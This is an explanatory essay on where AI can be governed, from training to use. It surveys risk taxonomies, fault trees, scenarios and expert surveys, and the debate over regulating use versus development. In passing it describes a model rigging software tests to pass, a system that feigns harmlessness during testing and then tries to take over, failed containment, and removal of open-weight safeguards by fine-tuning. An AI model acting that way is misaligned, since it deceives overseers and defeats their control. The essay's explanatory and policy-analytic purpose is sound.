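# How AI development can lead to good or bad outcomes, and the case for governing development as well as use

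## The stages at which AI can be governed

AI governance is the body of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people research, develop, release and use artificial intelligence. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, defines it similarly. A government that wants to prevent some harm from AI can intervene at any stage from research to use. For example, it can set conditions on the company that builds a system, on the system's release, or on the people who use it. Where to intervene is one of the main disputes in AI policy.

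The dispute centres on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed size or amount of computation. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who drew on a series of workshops in 2023, noted that people also use "frontier" for any model above some level of danger. Over time the two definitions come to cover different models, since a model that was dangerous when new is still dangerous after better ones have overtaken it.

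### From research to internal use

Before a model is trained, researchers decide on its structure and the data it will learn from, and executives decide how much money and computing power to spend. They can still change any of these choices at this point, or decide not to build the model at all. Choices about data have especially lasting effects. Developers can filter out texts on, say, how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, rate such filtering among the most durable defences available, because nobody can later reactivate a capability that the model never learned. However, a user can still give the model the missing information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model more than ten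 times as resistant to learning the material afterwards as safeguards added late in training did.

The next stage is the large training run, or pre-training. A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During the run, computers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The company's leaders decide to start the run and can halt it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) noted that most developers rely on a few cloud companies for computing and that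 a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, which may give governments a way to influence development. Once the run is over, it is hard to remove what the model has learned. Tse and colleagues report that techniques for making a model forget tend to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it.

The model this run produces has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant. In further training, or post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. At this stage the company shapes the model's manner, the requests it refuses and, so far as anyone can, its aims. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to rig the tests instead of writing code that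 works. Developers alternate this training with testing, so a fault is still fairly easy to correct, provided somebody notices it.

Before a model is released, staff and sometimes outside evaluators measure what it can do, including dangerous things, and try to break its safeguards. The results bear on whether to release the model, restrict it or train it further, a decision that companies in the United States still largely make for themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) described a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which AI companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The first deadlines followed in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies,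 including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, with no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and sometimes they never release it. This internal use may include writing code and running experiments for the next model. If AI came to do much of the work of building more capable AI, and each new system did the same for its successor, the result would be recursive self-improvement. The company can still restrict, retrain or switch off a model at this stage, but outsiders may not know there is a decision to make. Few laws cover internal use. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of one that does. The law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send summaries to a state office every three months, unless they set another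 reasonable schedule.

### Release and use

A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on computers it controls and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. It can then screen requests, close the accounts of people who abuse the service, correct a fault for everybody at once, or withdraw the model. Alternatively, the company can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Some companies take an intermediate approach, in which they keep the weights but let customers fine-tune the model (train it a little further for their own purposes).

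Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, whereas a company that keeps them closed can still release them later. Websites can delete the files, which stops many casual users, but anyone with a copy can keep it, share it or upload it elsewhere. If a researcher then discovers a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it. Users can also remove safeguards. A filter that screens requests is separate software that anyone running the model can trivially disable, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights last somewhat longer, but further training can remove them, often quickly. One skilled team can strip the safeguards and share the result with people who do not know how to do it themselves.

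Theft of a model's weights would have much the same effect, though the *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

Open release is not harmful in itself. Researchers can examine an open-weight model far more closely than a hosted one, a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of small languages can adapt it to their needs. The *International AI Safety Report* allows that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. But because release is irreversible, any decision that depends on being able to correct the model later has to be made before publication. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes every step before release more important. The issue is pressing because open-weight models trail the best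 closed ones by only several months, according to the *Singapore Consensus* estimate. Developers can at least release a model in stages. The Chinese company Z.AI, which wrote its risk framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through a programming interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

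After a model is released, many more people make decisions about it. Other companies build it into products, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service agent for a bank, and choose which data and tools it can reach and what it may do without a person's approval. They can usually change these settings at any time. Some companies also train the model further. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the European Union's AI Act treats such a company as a model provider in its own right only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Users decide what to ask for, whether to trust the answer and what to do with it. The developer then uses their complaints and habits to train the model again, so some development happens long after the first release.

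### What a rule can attach to

Every stage involves something that a rule can regulate. The last two examples in the table are illustrations; the others come from laws or export controls that governments have adopted.

| The rule attaches to | Stage it reaches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Before training | US export controls of 2022 on advanced AI chips |
| Training runs | Before or during training | EU duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of computation |
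| Companies | All of development, including internal use | California's duty on large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk |
| Models | Testing, and updates after release | EU duty to evaluate the most capable models, including by simulated attack |
| Releases | The moment outsiders get access | California's duty to publish a report on a new frontier model before or at release |
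| Applications | Building into products | A safety standard for medical software, whichever model it contains |
| Users | Use | A ban on breaking into other people's computers |

Rules on training runs and models often rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total. The EU's threshold is 10^25, a tenth of California's. EU law presumes that a model above it matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk", though the provider may argue otherwise. Thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. But computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. Toner and Fist warned that new methods may need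 less of it, and that companies will have a reason to use creative accounting to stay below the threshold, much as people split bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 at which American banks must report them.

### Governing development and governing use

Governing development means setting rules for the research, training, testing and internal company use that take place before outsiders can use a model. Governing use means setting rules for what people and organisations do with a model after its release. A rule that a model must pass certain tests before release governs development, because the developer has to comply before anyone else has access.

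Legal texts do not always draw the line in the same place, and they differ most on internal use. California law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so it needs separate clauses to cover a company's own use. The definition that accompanies the EU AI Act's *Article 51* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a service for others, or in ones that affect people's rights. The duty to notify can also begin before release, as soon as the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold, so a law that seems to be about products can also cover part of their development.

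Suppose a new model is very good at finding software flaws that could let an intruder into a hospital's or a bank's computers. Defenders want it so they can repair the flaws before anyone exploits them, and attackers want the same skill so they can break in. This is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence up to the end of 2025, already describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

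Governing use places no restrictions on the model itself. The government prosecutes people who break into computers, whether or not they use AI. It might also require hospitals and banks to repair known flaws within a set number of days, and require companies that host models to close the accounts of customers who are planning attacks. Defenders keep full access to the model. The weak point is enforcement, because police have to find the attacker, who may work for a foreign state and care little about the penalty. If the model's weights are open, there is also no account to close.

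Governing development means regulating AI companies before they release a model. A government can require a company to measure how well its model breaks into test networks, guard the weights against theft and, if the model proves too capable, add safeguards or give trusted defenders access first. A stricter rule could forbid training such a model. Only a handful of companies have to comply, and they do so before the first attack. But this approach depends heavily on the quality of the tests, and delaying release to keep the model from criminals also prevents small firms from using it to check their own software.

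Existing laws can treat AI-enabled cyberattacks differently depending on whether a model or a person carries them out. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a frontier model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. That clause does not cover a human hacker who uses the model as an assistant, however large the damage, so that case is left to other laws.

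### The question and five answers to it

People disagree about whether it is enough to govern how AI is used and, if not, what governments or companies must govern earlier, and how early. Their answers fall into five broad views. Some would regulate harmful uses and leave development free. A second group would have outsiders test and audit the few companies at the frontier. A third group, supporters of pacing, would limit how fast frontier capabilities advance without ending development. A fourth would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task, and would build other kinds of AI instead. A fifth believes that who leads matters most, so the countries or companies they trust must stay ahead of their rivals.

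## How the routes to good and bad outcomes are mapped

People who hold these five views often have different pathways in mind. A pathway is a chain of choices and events that leads from building AI systems to a good or bad outcome. Somebody who mainly fears criminals with AI tools has reason to concentrate on use, while somebody who fears that a system will escape its developer's control has to look earlier, perhaps before release. Researchers have mapped the pathways by sorting them by cause, drawing them as logical trees and writing scenarios. Every map includes assumptions about who can control events and when, and those assumptions affect which policies look sensible.

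### Sorting harms by cause

An early attempt, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), classifies dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment (roughly, release) and by what made them dangerous. The table gives examples for each combination.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody's intent | A military builds an autonomous weapon, or an insider sabotages the software | A hacker reverses the objective of a cancer-treatment system, so that it tries to increase cases |
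| Somebody's mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human safety | The system misunderstands an instruction, or a user gives a badly considered one |
| The surroundings | Researchers run a complete AI program from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | A cosmic ray changes a bit in the hardware |
| The system itself | A system that improves itself develops aims of its own | A system that pretended to be harmless during testing tries to take over |

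Some of these are far-fetched, but the scheme has lasted. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from many earlier lists, used it as the starting point for its own classification by cause because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited.

The two columns correspond only roughly to governing development and governing use, because the line between them is not firm. Yampolskiy lists an AI that activists free from a laboratory under "after deployment", although its developer never meant to release it. He calls the distinction "very blurry" for systems that keep modifying themselves. A fault introduced during training can also cause harm years later, when the system is in use, even though the best chance to prevent it came during development.

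Yampolskiy considers deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault on purpose. His argument shows how bad such a system could be, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

Many people divide the risks more simply into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm and away from the pressures that led to it. In their example, an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse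 than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, in which AI changes people's incentives, or existing incentives make AI more dangerous. For example, AI might help a country find its rival's hidden nuclear missiles. The rival would then have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if every AI system worked as intended and nobody misused one. In cases like this, changing the behaviour of one person or company may leave the risk about the same, because others face the same pressures. Reducing the risk requires changing everyone's incentives at once, which is hard within a country and harder between countries.

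These categories overlap, and the Uber crash could go in more than one. Negligence is particularly hard to place. One commenter on the blog post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* put negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, so the word "accident" need not excuse anybody. Because the categories overlap, it would be a mistake to estimate what share of the danger is "misuse" and direct the same share of policy at users.

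### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead sorts risks of human extinction or permanent collapse by how quickly they unfold, calling them decisive or accumulative. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, typically a misaligned superintelligence taking control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society for years until it cannot recover from a shock.

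Her illustration of the accumulative kind is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot organise a joint response.

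For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes international monitoring and strict rules for advanced AI development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She would combine the two approaches because central control of a few laboratories would not detect damage that builds up across thousands of ordinary applications.

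In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow route to a bad outcome that requires neither a final shock nor an AI that seeks power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, competition pushes firms and states to replace people, and those that refuse lose out to rivals. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them do so. A government that lives mainly on taxes from AI companies would resemble an oil state that can ignore its citizens.

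Some obvious remedies might only shift the problem from the economy to politics. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would have money but would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies can meanwhile use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which brings them more wealth. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because every system could do what it was told while people as a whole lost their influence.

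This route also gives little warning, because the economy might grow quickly, crime might fall and public services might improve while people were losing control. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring human influence directly, for instance by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also propose limits on AI influence and stronger human control over important institutions, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

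In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both gradual accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or rights may organise against AI, perhaps before the technology arrives, so history could branch or reverse. He adds that conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI might itself be among the largest disruptions. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of steady decline. But resistance does appear in both accounts. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, and her model allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process would itself weaken people's means of noticing it and coordinating against it. The disagreement is about whether resistance would succeed. Past revolts are an imperfect guide, because the rulers of the time still needed people to work and fight for them.

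### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to show which conditions have to occur together to cause an accident, for example at a nuclear power plant. A list of causes does not show this. They put the accident at the top and work down through the events that could produce it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree for one kind of disaster. People build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, and it becomes superintelligent, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

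1. Self-improvement can in fact produce a superintelligence.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Since an AND gate joins the six, preventing any one of them prevents this catastrophe. Further down, OR gates make prevention harder. A seed AI could come from a new design or from a digital copy of a human brain, among other sources, so blocking one source leaves the rest open. Barrett and Baum also mark places where people could intervene. Review boards could stop risky projects or cut off their funding, funders could support safety research, and developers could restrict what the AI can reach. The two warn that review boards might miss secret projects and have no power over projects abroad.

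The tree also shows why timing matters. People can correct a system as it develops if it improves itself slowly, but if self-improvement is very fast, nobody can step in once it starts, and safety depends on the original design. Barrett and Baum cite arguments that building a seed AI earlier would make the process slower, because the available hardware and software would be weaker. Delay could therefore make the system harder to correct, though it would also leave more time to work out a safe design.

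Barrett and Baum labelled one gate in their tree "AND/OR?" because nobody knew whether either safety measures built in before launch or measures taken during self-improvement would be enough alone, or whether both had to work. To illustrate how much this matters, suppose each set of measures has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the other. If either set is enough, safety fails only when both do, with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If both are necessary, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

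Choosing what to put at the top of the tree is partly a moral decision. Barrett and Baum assume, for their model, that losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe for humanity. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, so they would need a different tree.

### A worked example

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because too many were highly uncertain. The following example uses invented numbers to show what a calculation would involve.

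Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that somebody builds powerful AI. If they do, it could lead to catastrophe in three ways:

- **Loss of control.** The AI is misaligned with probability 0.2, and if so, control of it fails with probability 0.25. Together these give 0.05.
- **Misuse.** A malicious group tries to use the AI for an attack with probability 0.4, and if so, society's defences fail with probability 0.1. Together these give 0.04.
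- **Structural harm.** Competition or the erosion of institutions leads to catastrophe with probability 0.10.

If the three routes are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.90, or about 0.82. The total risk is therefore 0.8 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.90), or about 14.3%. The next table shows how the total risk changes if a policy halves one or more of the numbers.

| Change | Total risk |
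|---|---|
| No change | 14.3% |
| Halve the chance that defences against misuse fail (0.1 to 0.05) | 13.0% |
| Halve the chance of misalignment (0.2 to 0.1) | 12.6% |
| Halve the chance of structural harm (0.10 to 0.05) | 10.7% |
| Halve all three routes | 7.4% |
| Halve the chance that anyone builds powerful AI (0.8 to 0.4) | 7.2% |

Halving the chance of building powerful AI reduces the total risk most because all three routes depend on it. It also halves the chance of getting the benefits, since the probability that somebody builds powerful AI and no catastrophe follows drops from about 66% to 33%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the benefits are worth and whether people could still have them later, and the total risk doesn't measure either of these.

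The sum also leaves out any dependence between the routes. A race between companies might make developers careless about alignment and security and put pressure on governments, making the three harms more likely to occur together. With each route's probability unchanged, the total could be as low as 8%, if the two rarer harms occurred only alongside structural harm, or as high as 15.2%, if no two harms ever occurred together. Policy could reduce all three harms by addressing a shared cause. If slowing the race halved the probability of each route, it would reduce the total risk almost as much as halving the chance of building powerful AI, and would preserve more of the benefits.

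The 0.8 is the chance that *anybody* builds powerful AI, which no single company or country controls. Suppose a strict law in one country lowers it to 0.75, because developers elsewhere carry on. The risk then falls only slightly, to 13.4%. If those developers are also less careful, and the chance of misalignment rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the risk becomes 15.1%, higher than before the law.

### Scenarios

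Scenarios show how rivals react to each other over time better than fault trees do. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears AI could cause human extinction. The table gives their ratings of the risks. "Lock-in" means a harmful situation that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

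| Scenario | What has to work | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The US government stays ahead, controls its own AI and turns its lead into lasting dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Private companies manage the dangers with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
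| Threat of sabotage | Rival states can see each other's projects and disrupt them in time | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher prefer the halt because they believe nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. If alignment turned out to be easy, their two "high" ratings for loss of control would fall, and the halt would lose much of its advantage. They list slow AI benefits among the halt's disadvantages and fast economic benefit among the advantages of a light touch. They also say that the scenarios are illustrative and that reality will probably mix them.

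*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out five scenarios without arguing for one course. They differ in whether AI systems doing AI research make progress fast or progress stays gradual, and in whether one dominant developer or several competing ones lead. The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and each has two endings.

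In Plateau, for example, progress slows and AI settles into useful but narrow applications. The scenario has two endings, which share their first two years. In one, people have time to adapt, prices stay low and companies strengthen their defences against cybercrime. In the other, a late breakthrough produces a much more capable agent, and a rival company publishes the weights of a similar model with new safeguards. A research group removes the safeguards, and hackers use the altered model to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. The main scenario is already out of date, because it has capabilities levelling off by late 2026 and they did not.

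The number of CFG's scenarios that end a certain way does not indicate how likely that kind of future is, and the think tank deliberately assigned no probabilities. It started with the 512 possible combinations of answers to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether 20 or more countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding safety agreement. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest and revised them with advice from 20 outside experts. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but thought cases of misuse would be more useful to policymakers. A reader who did not know this might conclude that publishing a powerful model always ends badly.

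### Routes to good outcomes

Most of these maps focus on harm, although Barrett and Baum note that much of their tree would also apply to a superintelligence that acts safely. Good outcomes need their own map, because avoiding a catastrophe does not by itself produce benefits such as curing diseases or teaching children to read.

*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) divides the expected benefits into three groups. The first is longer and better lives. AI had already outperformed radiologists at predicting breast cancer from mammograms, and DeepMind's AlphaFold had made substantial progress in predicting the shapes of proteins, which could help researchers treat disease. AI could also tailor lessons and medical treatment to each person. The second is progress on problems that societies share. AI can help forecast epidemics, match electricity supply to demand, find materials for storing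 energy and identify which policies work. The third group, which is the most speculative, is moral progress and cooperation. Better translation could help countries work together, and an AI adviser might help people see gaps in their moral reasoning.

These benefits depend on at least three conditions, one of which is safe design. A diagnostic system that outperforms doctors on average could still put many lives at risk if an attacker can fool it or it fails in many hospitals on the same day. Asking a person to approve each decision may not help when a system acts too fast or its reasoning is too hard to follow. Developers therefore have to do much of the safety work before release, though hospitals also have to install the system properly and watch for faults.

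Another condition is wide access. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* warns that people with little money may be unable to afford advances such as personalised healthcare, and that rich countries may benefit sooner than poor ones. The largest companies have the most data, computing power and talent, which help them build better products and attract more of all three. Publishing a model's weights spreads access, but it also gives the model to attackers. The benefits can also be spread while the developer keeps control of the weights. For instance, a public health service could pay for a hosted diagnostic tool and offer it to every patient.

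AI's benefits also depend on working institutions to test new medicines, protect patients' records, tax the profits and retrain people who lose their jobs. Citizens need a way to object when the system treats them badly. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI could weaken these institutions just as society comes to rely on them more. AI companies cannot build them alone, and reforms can take many years, so the work may have to start well before the AI that makes it necessary exists.

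All three conditions must hold at once. A safe medical AI system helps few people if only the rich can afford it, and an unsafe one does harm even if everyone can use it. Rules for developers can improve safety and influence the terms of release, but they cannot by themselves fund hospitals or give workers a share of the gains.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to compare specific AI risks. In this method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. It covered 24 categories of risk from *The AI risk repository*, and each expert estimated severity only for the categories they knew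 about.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments took no additional measures against AI risks (business as usual), then assuming that they made cost-effective efforts to reduce them (pragmatic mitigations). These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm.

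| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as an AI race | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%. The experts evidently thought ordinary measures would help a good deal but leave substantial risks.

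The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, saying that misinformation is better tackled through the platforms than through the individuals who share it. The ratings support putting duties on developers. However, Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the ratings cannot show whether audits, a slowdown or a ban would be best. They also described "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly, and the experts may have imagined different policies.

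There are other reasons to be cautious about the percentages. Losses can meet the financial threshold while falling far short of the end of civilisation, and the researchers had raised it from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

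The 24 figures also should not be combined into one. With a 5% chance for each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% if the risks were independent and 5% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

### Finding places to intervene

Maps are most useful for finding places to intervene. They can show that a safeguard blocks only one of several routes, or that a rule takes effect after the last good chance to prevent the harm. A measure that helps on several maps is a stronger candidate than one that helps on only one. Reducing the pressure to race is one such measure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace accidents to competition, Barnett and Scher list racing among the factors that make every major risk worse, and the Delphi experts thought mitigations could more than halve the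 chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics. This does not show how to slow a race, but it gives people who fear misuse, misalignment or the slow erosion of institutions a reason to look for ways.

No map yet gives a reliable probability of catastrophe. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate how often control fails, and expert opinion cannot fully make up for this. The total also depends on which routes the map includes. If somebody adds a war route with a probability of 0.05 to the invented example, the estimated risk rises from 14.3% to 17.6%, although nothing in the world has changed. If the structural route already included war, the new total includes some disasters twice.

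## The case for governing uses and leaving development free

Supporters of governing uses believe that a model does harm only when somebody uses it. They want the law to deal with that person or organisation, and to leave researchers and companies free to build models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) gave an early version of the argument. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, was responding to a proposal for safety standards on frontier models. Many of the proposal's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Howard described a model as a mathematical function that only turns some numbers into others, and concluded that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity".

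*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) makes the case on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has a financial stake in how governments regulate them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest version in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in control of them. They think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, and they call regulators' emphasis on use over development "appropriate", with some exceptions such as transparency.

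### Harm depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out their central argument a year earlier, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Suppose a criminal asks a model for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that the details are behind a link. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the model has no access to it. A marketing department might ask for much the same text. The only sure way to stop a model from writing such phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Filters that scan incoming mail and block known bad sites are a better defence, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

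Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model that was certain never to help one would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. Even a model that produced only true statements could help a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. They say models should refuse to make sexual images of children, for example, because these are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and other failures.

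A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of these points but objects to the blanket conclusion. It argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the product or its setting, and that people have to judge where each one belongs. Jérémie Harris went further in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca. He said that some extreme risks come "irreducibly" from the model, and that regulating a general-purpose system one use at a time could not keep up, because nobody can count its uses.

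The phishing example shows that refusals cannot stop an attacker who hides the purpose of each request. The example is less convincing for a model that can plan and carry out a whole cyberattack, since its developer can test for that ability before release. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted testers to look for such abilities to give defenders early warning. They thought outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that found its model could help hackers, and could not prevent this, would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

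### Existing law and unforeseen uses

If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how companies make hammers. Perault applies the same reasoning to AI. Fraud, discrimination and unfair trading are illegal whatever tool a person uses, and "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". Congress likewise let engineers develop the internet's basic protocols freely and regulated the websites and services built on them. In his view, governments may lack the capacity to enforce existing law. Prosecutors may need technical training, for instance, and agencies may need to share what they know.

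Some older laws already govern how AI is used. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* cites HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare but still controls how AI tools handle patients' data. Where old laws leave a gap, a government can write a new rule about the conduct. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, banned fake product reviews without targeting the companies whose models can write them. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews Take the Right Approach to Regulating AI* defends this choice by arguing that a model could hardly tell a spammer from a real customer who wants help with a review.

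The comparison with a hammer favours this case, because governments do regulate how companies make some products, such as aircraft and medicines, whose defects can kill many people before any court can act. However, a regulator knows what an aircraft is for and can say what would make it safe. This is much harder for a model that may both help with homework and run part of a factory. Safety engineers usually assess a system in the setting where it will work, which for a self-driving car means particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety, and contrasts it with upstream safety, which considers a model's dangers apart from any particular application.

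An article in Fortune (2026) argues that tests before release cannot replace oversight of models in use, because a regulator would have to anticipate every harmful task, setting and tool, including tools not yet invented. It proposes continuous evaluation in the real world, similar to how governments oversee drivers and doctors.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe an example of testing that failed in this way. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. The example supports checking systems in use, since people discovered the problem in hospitals. But Epic made the mistake during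 development, and an outside reviewer with access to the design might have caught it before any patient was at risk.

### Small companies and open models

Rules on development cost money to follow. Perault points out that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while a start-up cannot, so strict rules could leave consumers with fewer products to choose from. Howard feared that if only licensed companies could hold the most powerful models and everyone else had to use a restricted service, the people inside those companies would have an enormous advantage and might become more powerful than any state. He wanted open models instead, so that many experts could study the dangers and build defences.

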